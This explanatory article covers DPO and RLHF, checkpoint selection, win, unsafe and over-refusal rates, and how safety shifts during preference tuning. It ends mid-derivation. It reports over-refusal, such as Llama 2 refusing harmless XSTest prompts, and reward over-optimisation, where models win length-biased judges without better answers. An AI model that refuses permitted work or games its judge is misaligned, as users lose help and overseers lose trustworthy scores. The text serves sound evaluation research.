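# How to compare the safety of preference-tuned models fairly when their training budgets differ

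## Preference tuning, checkpoints and the scores they produce

Preference tuning is a late stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements of which of two answers is better. By then the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, and has usually also been trained to imitate good answers. Preference tuning makes the model more likely to give answers people like and, where the judgements cover dangerous requests, to decline those requests.

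Readers who compare two developers' published scores for preference-tuned models usually want to know whose method is better. But a score also depends on how long the developer trained the model, how many versions it tried and which version it reported.

### From example answers to preference pairs

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. The usual first step in teaching it to answer is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes SFT on about 13,000 prompts, with a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking can be split into preference pairs, each made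 of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. In a pair meant to teach safety, the prompt might ask for help with a crime and the better answer might be a refusal.

The labels are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a second contractor would have chosen differently in roughly one comparison in four.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns the pairs into a number that a model can maximise. Developers first train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

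$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for the prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. $p$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%.

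The language model then trains to produce answers with high reward, under a restraint. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\ -\ \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model, with its weights kept fixed. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $D$ and answers that $\pi_\theta$ generates. The learned reward is $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ is the reward model's weights.

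KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. For one prompt, it is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the tuned model's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer. If every answer the tuned model gives is ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, the divergence is $\log 10$, about 2.3. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Some penalty is necessary because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it trained on, and a language model that moves far enough from the reference can get high rewards for poor text.

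### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in that paper, does without the separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It gets there by algebra. The objective above has a known best solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the awkward term cancels. What remains contains nothing but the language model and its reference, so developers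 can train on the pairs directly by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

with $y_w$ for the better answer, $y_l$ for the worse one, and $D$ now the set of preference pairs.

Before training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on that pair falls to 0.63. With $\beta = 0.01$, it barely changes, and the gap between the two logarithms would have to be ten times as wide for the loss to reach 0.63. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move far from the reference,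 just as it does in RLHF.

Each update makes better answers more probable and worse ones less probable. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

### Why one run yields many models

At each training step, the software takes a batch of pairs, works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss, and makes that change. The learning rate sets the size of the change. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

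In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models on 258,622 preference pairs, using 128 per step, so one epoch took about 2,031 steps. Most of their learning rates were between one and four millionths. They saved the weights every 200 steps. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, a complete model that can answer prompts, be evaluated and be released to the public. Each run produced eleven checkpoints, including the final one. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, they tried 18 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. This gave them 198 candidates, meaning checkpoints that someone could have chosen to report, all from the same starting model, dataset and method.

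The candidates differed widely on Elo, a rating scale borrowed from chess. Among the finished 4-billion-parameter runs, the best setting scored about 295 points above the worst, which gives it an estimated 84.5% chance of winning a single comparison between the two. The worst settings produced models that scored below the SFT model they started from. Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, so part of the 295-point gap could be due to chance.

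The last checkpoint is not necessarily the best one to use. The InstructGPT team ran SFT for 16 epochs. Loss on held-out data began to worsen after the first epoch, but human ratings kept improving, and the team chose its final SFT model by reward-model score on a validation set. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that win rates can also fall as preference tuning continues.

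### Win rate, unsafe rate and over-refusal rate

All three scores need a judge, the person or model that labels the answers. Today the judge is often another language model following written instructions.

A win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed opponent's, so it means little unless one knows the opponent. In the evaluations that Mahadik and colleagues ran, the opponent on the MT-Bench benchmark was the SFT checkpoint from which the run had started, while on AlpacaEval 2.0 it was a set of answers from GPT-4. A 60 per cent win rate against the first is not equivalent to 60 per cent against the second. Smaller conventions also affect the score. On Arena-Hard, the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and a tie counted as half a win, whereas on MT-Bench the tuned model's answer always came first.

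The unsafe rate is the share of answers to harmful prompts that the judge labels harmful, so lower is safer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, stress that the rate applies only to a particular judge, set of prompts and way of running the model. When they switched on the "thinking" mode of a small Qwen3 model, which makes it reason in writing before it answers, the unsafe rate of its final answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% without any change to its weights. They also do not count a missing answer as a refusal, which is sensible because a model that breaks off before answering would otherwise look safe.

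The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A safe and useful answer exists, so refusing counts against the model.

A single prompt can affect each score differently. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Suppose one model replies that it cannot help with killing, and another gives the command. A judge comparing the two replies prefers the command, so the second model gains a win. The refusal raises the first model's over-refusal rate. Neither model's unsafe rate changes, because that rate excludes harmless prompts.

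In the matching harmful prompt, Röttger and colleagues replaced "a Python process" with "a person". If the first model again refuses and the second again complies, the second model's unsafe rate goes up. Which model wins the comparison depends on the judge's instructions. The InstructGPT contractors, for instance, prioritised helpfulness when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

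Some answers are also borderline. With its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the harmless XSTest prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, for example by objecting and then answering anyway. Its over-refusal rate is 38%, or nearly 60% if partial refusals are included.

### Why the unsafe rate cannot stand alone

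A model that refuses every prompt has an unsafe rate of zero. Röttger and colleagues call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless", and its over-refusal rate, which is 100%, is what gives it away. Real models fall in between, and not along a tidy line. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured 21 open models, with these results for five of them on the OR-Bench prompts:

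| Model (safest first) | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Falcon-3-7B's unsafe rate is a sixth of a percentage point lower than Qwen-2.5-7B's, but Falcon refuses nearly twelve times as many harmless prompts. Airavata does badly on both measures.

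Across all 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the unsafe rate and the over-refusal rate. Cui and colleagues had found a very strong rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal across 32 models, and Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, again report a tight coupling on a panel that includes newer models such as GPT-5. These studies test different models and also define "safe" differently. Cui and colleagues count how often a model rejects harmful prompts, so they are comparing two refusal rates, and a model that refuses readily will score high on both. Al Hasan and Biswas count harmful content, so a model passes if it engages with a harmful prompt without producing anything harmful. This difference in definition probably explains much of the disagreement. The over-refusal rate has to be reported in either case, because a lower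 unsafe rate may simply reflect more refusing if the two are correlated, and neither rate can be predicted from the other if they are not.

### Two developers, one recipe

Suppose two developers, A and B, start from the same SFT model, use the same preference pairs and run DPO with the same code. A publishes the unsafe rate of its last checkpoint, 9%. B saves twenty checkpoints, measures the unsafe rate of each and publishes the lowest, 6%. Both figures are real measurements, but a reader would conclude that B has the safer method even though both developers used the same one.

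Three things can differ between A and B behind those two numbers.

1. The training budget, which is the steps, preference pairs or compute that go into one run. B's chosen checkpoint might come from step 600 and A's from step 2,000, or B might have trained for three times as long as A. "We used DPO" covers all of these.

2. The tuning budget, which is the number of settings, training seeds and checkpoints that a developer tries before choosing one. (A training seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples.) A tried one candidate and B tried twenty. Had B also gone through 18 settings, its 6% would be the best of 360.

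3. Selection, which is the rule that picks the candidate, together with the prompts on which the rule operates. A took the last checkpoint whatever its score. B took the lowest unsafe rate and published that same measurement, so any luck that helped the winner is still in the figure, an error known as selection bias. B's rule also ignored over-refusal, and the checkpoint it picked may be the one that refuses most.

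## How win rates change as preference tuning goes on

Later checkpoints in a run do not necessarily give better answers than earlier ones. In several experiments that track DPO through a run, the win rate rises and then falls while the training loss keeps improving, which researchers call over-optimisation.

### Why the loss can improve while the answers get worse

In RLHF, over-optimisation comes from the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers. The measured reward goes up while the true quality goes down.

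DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss has a similar weakness. For each pair in the dataset, the loss depends only on how much the better answer has gained in probability relative to the worse one. Suppose training makes the better answer ten times less probable than it was under the reference model, and the worse answer a thousand times less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.49, even though the model is now less likely to give the answer that people preferred. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which nobody has compared.

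In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues use a small example to show how loosely the loss constrains a model. A prompt has three possible answers. The dataset compares the first two answers twice, and each is preferred once. The third answer never appears in the dataset, as is true of a vast number of possible answers to a real prompt. If the reference model gives the first two answers equal probability, any model that keeps them equal reaches the lowest possible loss. Such a model could give each of them half the time, or it could give each of them 5% of the time and the third answer 90% of the time, even if the third answer is nonsense.

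Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on an artificial task with a single preference pair. DPO and two related methods moved much of the probability onto sequences outside the data, although the DPO results were noisy across repeats.

Early updates probably raise win rates by teaching broad habits that separate better answers from worse ones, such as covering the main point of a post, and these habits carry over to new prompts. Win rates may then fall because later updates mostly widen the gap between answers in pairs that the model already ranks correctly, while side effects on unseen answers build up.

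Papers differ on whether a falling probability for the better answers is itself a bad sign. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improve at first as this probability drops, and get worse only once it has dropped a long way. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) treats any drop below the reference model as a warning. It compares 16 DPO configurations for agents that carry out customer-service tasks with software tools. One configuration overfitted, and its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. Across the 16, a gain in the better answers' probability was a more useful guide to choosing a checkpoint than the size of the gap between better and worse answers. The tasks may explain the difference between the papers. A model can replace one acceptable summary of a post with another, but a banking request may have only one correct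 sequence of actions.

### A peak within the first epoch

Most of what researchers know about the shape of the curve comes from the main experiment in the 2024 study. Rafailov and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After SFT, they trained each size on about 92,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They tried three training objectives and seven values of $\beta$ at each size, for 63 combinations in total. A version of GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries, presented in random order.

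The three objectives behave differently once a pair is well separated. Let $x$ be $\beta$ times the gap between the two log ratios in the DPO loss.

| Objective | Loss on one pair | When $x$ grows past 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(x)$ | The loss keeps falling, from 0.31 at $x=1$ to 0.007 at $x=5$ |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | $\max(0,\,1-x)$ | The loss stays at zero |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | $(x-1)^2$ | The loss rises again |

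Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all over-optimised. Win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, so the models that had drifted furthest from the reference did worse than those in the middle. IPO, which pulls back a gap that has grown too wide, over-optimised least and generally ended with a lower KL divergence at the same $\beta$. DPO and SLiC performed alike, which is a little surprising because DPO never stops widening the gap, whereas a pair stops contributing to SLiC's loss at $x = 1$. This suggests that DPO's continued widening of the gap is not the only cause of over-optimisation.

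Runs with a small $\beta$, which allows more drift, did best after only 25% of the epoch. An epoch was about 720 steps at 128 pairs per step, so the peak came at around step 180, soon after the learning rate reached its full value at step 150. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the study evaluated only a few checkpoints per run.

Win rates declined sooner for smaller models. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from the reference model under the same settings and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

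With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small drop in one run could easily be chance. The evidence for a real effect is that the win-rate curve has the same shape across objectives and model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues also found this shape with a different model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, on a different dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

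To find the peak win rate, developers have to generate answers from the checkpoints and judge them, because the training statistics do not show where it is. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between the win rate and the model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs, and the loss did not predict the win rate any better.

### A formula for the rise and fall

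To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had proposed for RLHF in 2022:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

$R$ is the quality of the answers. Gao and his co-authors measured it with the score from a trusted "gold" reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues used the GPT-4 win rate instead. Since $R$ is zero when the model has not moved from the reference model, it is easiest to read as the gain over that model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve to measured results. **This $\beta$ is not the $\beta$ in the DPO loss**, which the developer chooses before training.

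The peak is where the slope is zero. Differentiating gives

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$$

which is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so the peak is at

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$$

The second derivative, $-\beta/d$, is negative, so this is a maximum. The gain returns to zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, where $d$ is $e$ times its value at the peak. Since KL divergence is $d^2$, it is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

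Take $\alpha/\beta = 2$. The peak is at $d = e \approx 2.72$, a KL divergence of about 7.4, and the gain returns to zero at $d = e^2 \approx 7.39$, a KL divergence of about 54.6. Between and around those points the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gain as a share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 74% |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 100% |
| 16 | 4.00 | 90% |
| 30 | 5.48 | 60% |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0% |

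Most of the gain in win rate comes early in tuning, and the win rate stays fairly flat around its peak. Two developers who stop at KL divergences of 7.4 and 16 would report similar results. A third who continues to 30 would lose two-fifths of the gain and might conclude that the method works poorly.

The evidence for this formula is weaker than the evidence that win rates rise and then fall. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The constants also depend on the model's size and the amount of preference data, so developers cannot use a fit from another project to decide where to stop tuning.

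### What happens in longer runs

A year later, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tracked several methods over two epochs, using Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR data and three training seeds. At $\beta = 0.01$, most of the methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, including some that earlier researchers had designed to prevent over-optimisation.

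In this experiment, the same "golden" reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the finished summaries, so the decline cannot come from a mismatch between labeller and judge. Such a mismatch could explain part of the decline in the Pythia experiments, where GPT-4's judgements may have differed from those of the people who labelled the data.

The method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, IS-DPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight:

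$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Each pair is weighted by how much more or less probable the model has made its two answers. This is importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to estimate an average over another. The weight is capped so that a few pairs cannot dominate training. If the model has made both answers in a pair ten times less probable, that pair counts for a hundredth as much. Training therefore slows down as the model moves away from the answers in the dataset, much like stopping the run early. At low $\beta$, the KL divergence levelled off at about 30, and the win rate stayed flat or kept improving through the second epoch.

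The size of IS-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO depends on when in training the two are compared. After two epochs at $\beta = 0.01$, DPO is well past its peak but IS-DPO is not, so comparing the best checkpoint of each would show a smaller gap. On a dialogue dataset, after one epoch at $\beta = 0.05$, IS-DPO's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers was 74.0% and DPO's was 71.1%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

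Longer training does not always hurt. The best-known example is Zephyr, a chat model based on the open model Mistral 7B. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) ran DPO for one to three epochs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from various models with scores from GPT-4. The model's answers kept improving after the first epoch, even though it already ranked every training pair correctly by then, which is normally a sign of overfitting. Its win rate on the original AlpacaEval, against an older OpenAI model, was 86.1% after one epoch and 90.6% after three, with standard errors of just over one percentage point. Its MT-Bench score rose from 7.00 to 7.34 out of 10.

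This held only for a model with one epoch of SFT. When Tunstall and colleagues started from a model with more SFT, longer DPO training made the results worse. A report of "three epochs of DPO" is therefore incomplete without the length of the SFT stage.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) helps to reconcile Zephyr with the other studies. Barla, Nevali and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, and one of their starting models was Zephyr's SFT version. After every epoch of DPO, they compared the model with the SFT model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. For all the base models they tried, which ranged from 7 to 34 billion parameters, the win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. Zephyr's three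 epochs may have ended before the decline began.

| Study | Models | Data | DPO's $\beta$ | Best point for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | TL;DR | Small values | About 25% of one epoch |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | 0.01 | 30–40% of the data |
| Tunstall and colleagues | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 0.1 | Three epochs, the longest they tried |
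| Barla and colleagues | Four models, 7B to 34B | UltraFeedback | 0.1 | After the first few epochs |

The early peaks come from summarisation with a small $\beta$, and the late ones come from general chat with a larger $\beta$. Because the task and $\beta$ change together, their effects can't be separated. The studies also differ in other ways. Barla and colleagues, for example, used a single seed and trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The safest conclusion is that the timing of the peak depends on the training setup. Stopping after one epoch would be far too late for some of these runs and too early for others.

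An epoch is also a poor unit because models trained for the same number of epochs can be at different points in their learning-rate schedules. In Zephyr's training, the learning rate declined steadily over the planned length of the run, so a checkpoint one epoch into a three-epoch run would not yet have had the small updates that come at the end of a one-epoch run. Comparing one developer's finished model with another's intermediate checkpoint can put the checkpoint at a disadvantage, even if both saw the same number of pairs.

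Barla and colleagues also tested the common practice of choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs. This picked a worse checkpoint than choosing by win rate. Checking the win rate after every epoch appears practical for an 8-billion-parameter model, although they say developers cannot monitor win rates during training. In their own timings, generating and judging the answers of a model that size took about half an hour on one recent GPU, compared with 3.6 hours to train for one epoch.

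Barla and colleagues propose a remedy, PEPO, that trains several copies of the model on separate parts of the data. At each token, it uses the lowest probability that any copy assigns. With enough copies, the win rate rose and then levelled off. When they compare PEPO with two rival remedies, they report each method at its own best epoch. This avoids penalising a method for an unlucky stopping point, but they chose those epochs using the same scores they published.

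### When longer answers win

A win rate can also rise because the answers get longer. Human and model judges often prefer a longer answer, even when the extra text adds nothing. If the preference data favours longer answers, a model trained on it with DPO will learn to write them. Rafailov and colleagues cite Park and others, who found that answers kept getting longer throughout DPO training, while the true win rate eventually stopped improving.

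A judge's preference for longer answers can raise a model's win rate even if its answers get no better. Suppose the tuned model's answers are always as good as its opponent's, and the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time. At step 200, the tuned model's answer is longer on half of the prompts and shorter on the rest, so its win rate is 50%. By step 2,000, it is longer on 90% of prompts, and the win rate has risen eight points to $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$.

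Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4, their judge, tends to favour verbose answers even when they may be incorrect. Some of Zephyr's improvement between one and three epochs could therefore come from longer answers.

Length-controlled scoring tries to remove this effect. It uses the judge's choices to estimate how much length influences them, then calculates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. In the example above, it would give about 50% at both steps. AlpacaEval 2.0 offers a length-controlled win rate, and some papers, such as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), now report it as their main score on that benchmark. Length-controlled and raw win rates measure different things, so a comparison needs the same kind from both developers.

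A length-controlled score corrects only for length, not for other habits a model can learn that judges favor, such as a confident tone or heavy use of lists. It can also undervalue a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

Some developers instead penalize long answers during training by adding a term to the DPO objective. When Rafailov and colleagues tried this on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate still peaked and then fell. They also measured how well an answer's length predicted how much training had raised its probability. Length was the best predictor in the weaker models, so raw win rates may be especially misleading for small models.

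The measured effect of the length penalty also depended on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues compared five methods on the dialogue dataset. With a reward model as the judge, length-penalised DPO came second at 83.9%, ahead of ordinary DPO at 81.8%. With GPT-4 as the judge, length-penalised DPO came last at 58.0%, while ordinary DPO scored 71.1%. GPT-4's bias towards longer answers may explain part of this reversal, but the penalty could also have cut useful content.

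## How safety scores change as preference tuning goes on

A model's win rate usually rises early in preference tuning, but its safety often gets worse. Many preference datasets mainly reward helpfulness, so a model can lose some of the refusals it learned during SFT while its answers to ordinary questions improve. Training on refusals can make a model refuse harmless prompts, and in some cases it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

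### Unsafe rates at each stage of OLMo 3

OLMo 3 is an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the weights from each stage of training. The family splits from a single base model into an Instruct branch, which answers directly, and a Think branch, which reasons in writing first. Latif and colleagues measured the unsafe rates of the 7-billion-parameter models on two benchmarks of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, with a small Claude model as the judge.

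| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| After RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT brought most of the improvement over the base model. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches and on both benchmarks. The final RL stage lowered it again in three of the four columns but raised it slightly for the Instruct model on AILuminate. The safest model in the table is the Instruct model after SFT, an intermediate version that few people would use.

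Some of these changes are too small to trust. When Latif and colleagues ran 436 SORRY-Bench prompts, the Instruct model gave about 13 unsafe answers after SFT, 23 after DPO and 17 after RL. On AILuminate's 1,200 prompts, the count rose from about 58 after SFT to about 107 after DPO, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The further rise to about 118 after RL could easily be due to chance.

SORRY-Bench comes with its own judge, a fine-tuned Mistral model that classifies whether an answer fulfils the harmful request. DPO made both branches less safe by this judge's scores too, raising the share of fulfilled requests from 14.2% to 24.9% for Instruct and from 34.9% to 46.3% for Think. These percentages are several times higher than the Claude judge's on the same prompts.

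The table doesn't isolate the effect of training time on safety, because each stage also differs from the one before it in data and objective, and only one model was released per stage. These differences can matter a lot. Five other OLMo 3 models went straight from the same base model to RL, each with different training data and objectives. The base model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 39.0%. RL lowered it to as little as 10.3%, after training on following instructions, and raised it to as much as 55.7%, after training on general tasks.

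### Refusals lost during DPO

Isolating the effect of preference tuning requires holding the data and the method fixed. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) did this in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained copies of it on another 500 million tokens from different sources. They trained one copy on ordinary web text and another on "safety text", which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

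After that, every copy went through the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which reward helpfulness. Lu and colleagues measured how many percentage points each model's refusal rate fell between the end of SFT and the end of DPO, averaged over three training seeds.

| Harmful prompts from | Refusal lost, web text | Refusal lost, safety text |
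|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average of the three | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

The losses are large. On the harmful XSTest prompts, the web-text model's refusals fell by more than half, although the DPO data included nothing meant to reduce them. The average losses varied little across seeds, with standard deviations below one point.

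The safety ranking of the two models reversed during DPO. After SFT, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful prompts on average and the safety-text model refused 88.2%. By the end of DPO, these averages had dropped to about 57% and 64%. A comparison at an early DPO checkpoint would have ranked the web-text model slightly higher, even though it finished clearly lower. Test results after SFT did not indicate that the ranking would reverse, because the models also had similar scores on general knowledge and on following instructions.

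The amount of refusal lost also depends on the training settings. When Lu and colleagues lowered the DPO learning rate from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$, both models lost less refusal, and the gap between them remained. With a lower learning rate, the same number of pairs moves the weights less, so lowering the rate may have the same effect as shortening the run. A developer who reports "one epoch of DPO on UltraFeedback" without the learning rate omits a setting that changes the safety score.

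Refusal can also fall by different amounts in two models that learn the target task equally well. Lu and colleagues showed this with RL rather than preference tuning, rewarding the web-text and safety-text models for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both models went from almost no correct answers to about 59%, with nearly the same learning curve. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 points in the safety-text model, a difference that can't be seen from the arithmetic scores alone.

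The size of these losses may not generalize, partly because the models had seen very little text by current standards. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from a checkpoint with about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. After DPO, the web-text version still refused about 85% of the harmful prompts on average, so it cannot have lost more than about 15 points. Larger and better-trained models may lose even less.

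The other reason is that a model that refuses less does not necessarily give more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared near the start. This test agreed with a trained classifier on 97–99% of answers, so it seems to detect refusals well enough. But when they used the same classifier to look for harmful content, they found at most a weak difference between the two models. The safety-text model also refused more of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, so some of the refusals it kept were ones users would not have wanted.

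### How rarely anyone measures safety within a run

Lu and colleagues measured refusal at many checkpoints within each DPO run, which is unusual. Most studies give one safety score before preference tuning and one after it, which would hide any peak or dip in between. The curves from Lu and colleagues cover only refusals of harmful prompts, in 1-billion-parameter models. Curves that track the win rate, the unsafe rate and the over-refusal rate together through one DPO run are very hard to find, so much of the evidence on how safety changes during tuning comes from other kinds of training.

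Latif and colleagues used evolution strategies to train VibeThinker, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. This method makes many slightly altered copies of the model, scores their answers and moves the weights towards the copies that did best. In one exploratory run, they recorded the unsafe rate every ten iterations. It rose from 18.3% at the first check to 21.4% at iteration 20, then fell at every later check, reaching 16.3% at iteration 50.

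Safety scores differed by five percentage points between iterations 20 and 50 of a run intended solely to improve safety. Some of that difference may be noise, because it comes from a single run.

A developer also cannot judge a model's safety from its training statistics. In their main experiment, Latif and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common RL method, using the same safety reward. GRPO reached the highest average reward in training, 0.855 out of 1, but its unsafe rate on 200 new harmful prompts was 15.2%, almost unchanged from 15.4% before training. The best version of evolution strategies had an average reward below 0.80 but reduced the unsafe rate to 9.9%. The methods used different numbers of training prompts, so this is not a controlled comparison. Reward and safety likely diverged because the training prompts came with a system prompt telling the model to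 refuse harmful requests, and the test prompts did not. The GRPO model may have learned to obey that instruction rather than to refuse without it.

### When training on refusals reduces refusals

A developer who wants DPO to make a model safer might include pairs in which both answers are refusals and one is better written. This can backfire because DPO can make even the better answer less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that the lost probability sometimes goes to answers with the opposite meaning. In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

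The reason is easiest to see with one-word answers. A language model gives each possible answer $y$ a score $w_y\cdot h$, where $h$ is a list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model and $w_y$ is a list of numbers that represents the answer. The probabilities follow from the scores, and the log of the ratio between the better and the worse answer is

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} = (w_{y_w}-w_{y_l})\cdot h$$

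To widen the gap, training moves $h$ in the direction $w_{y_w}-w_{y_l}$. If it moves by a distance $\eta$ times that vector, the score of any other answer $z$ changes by

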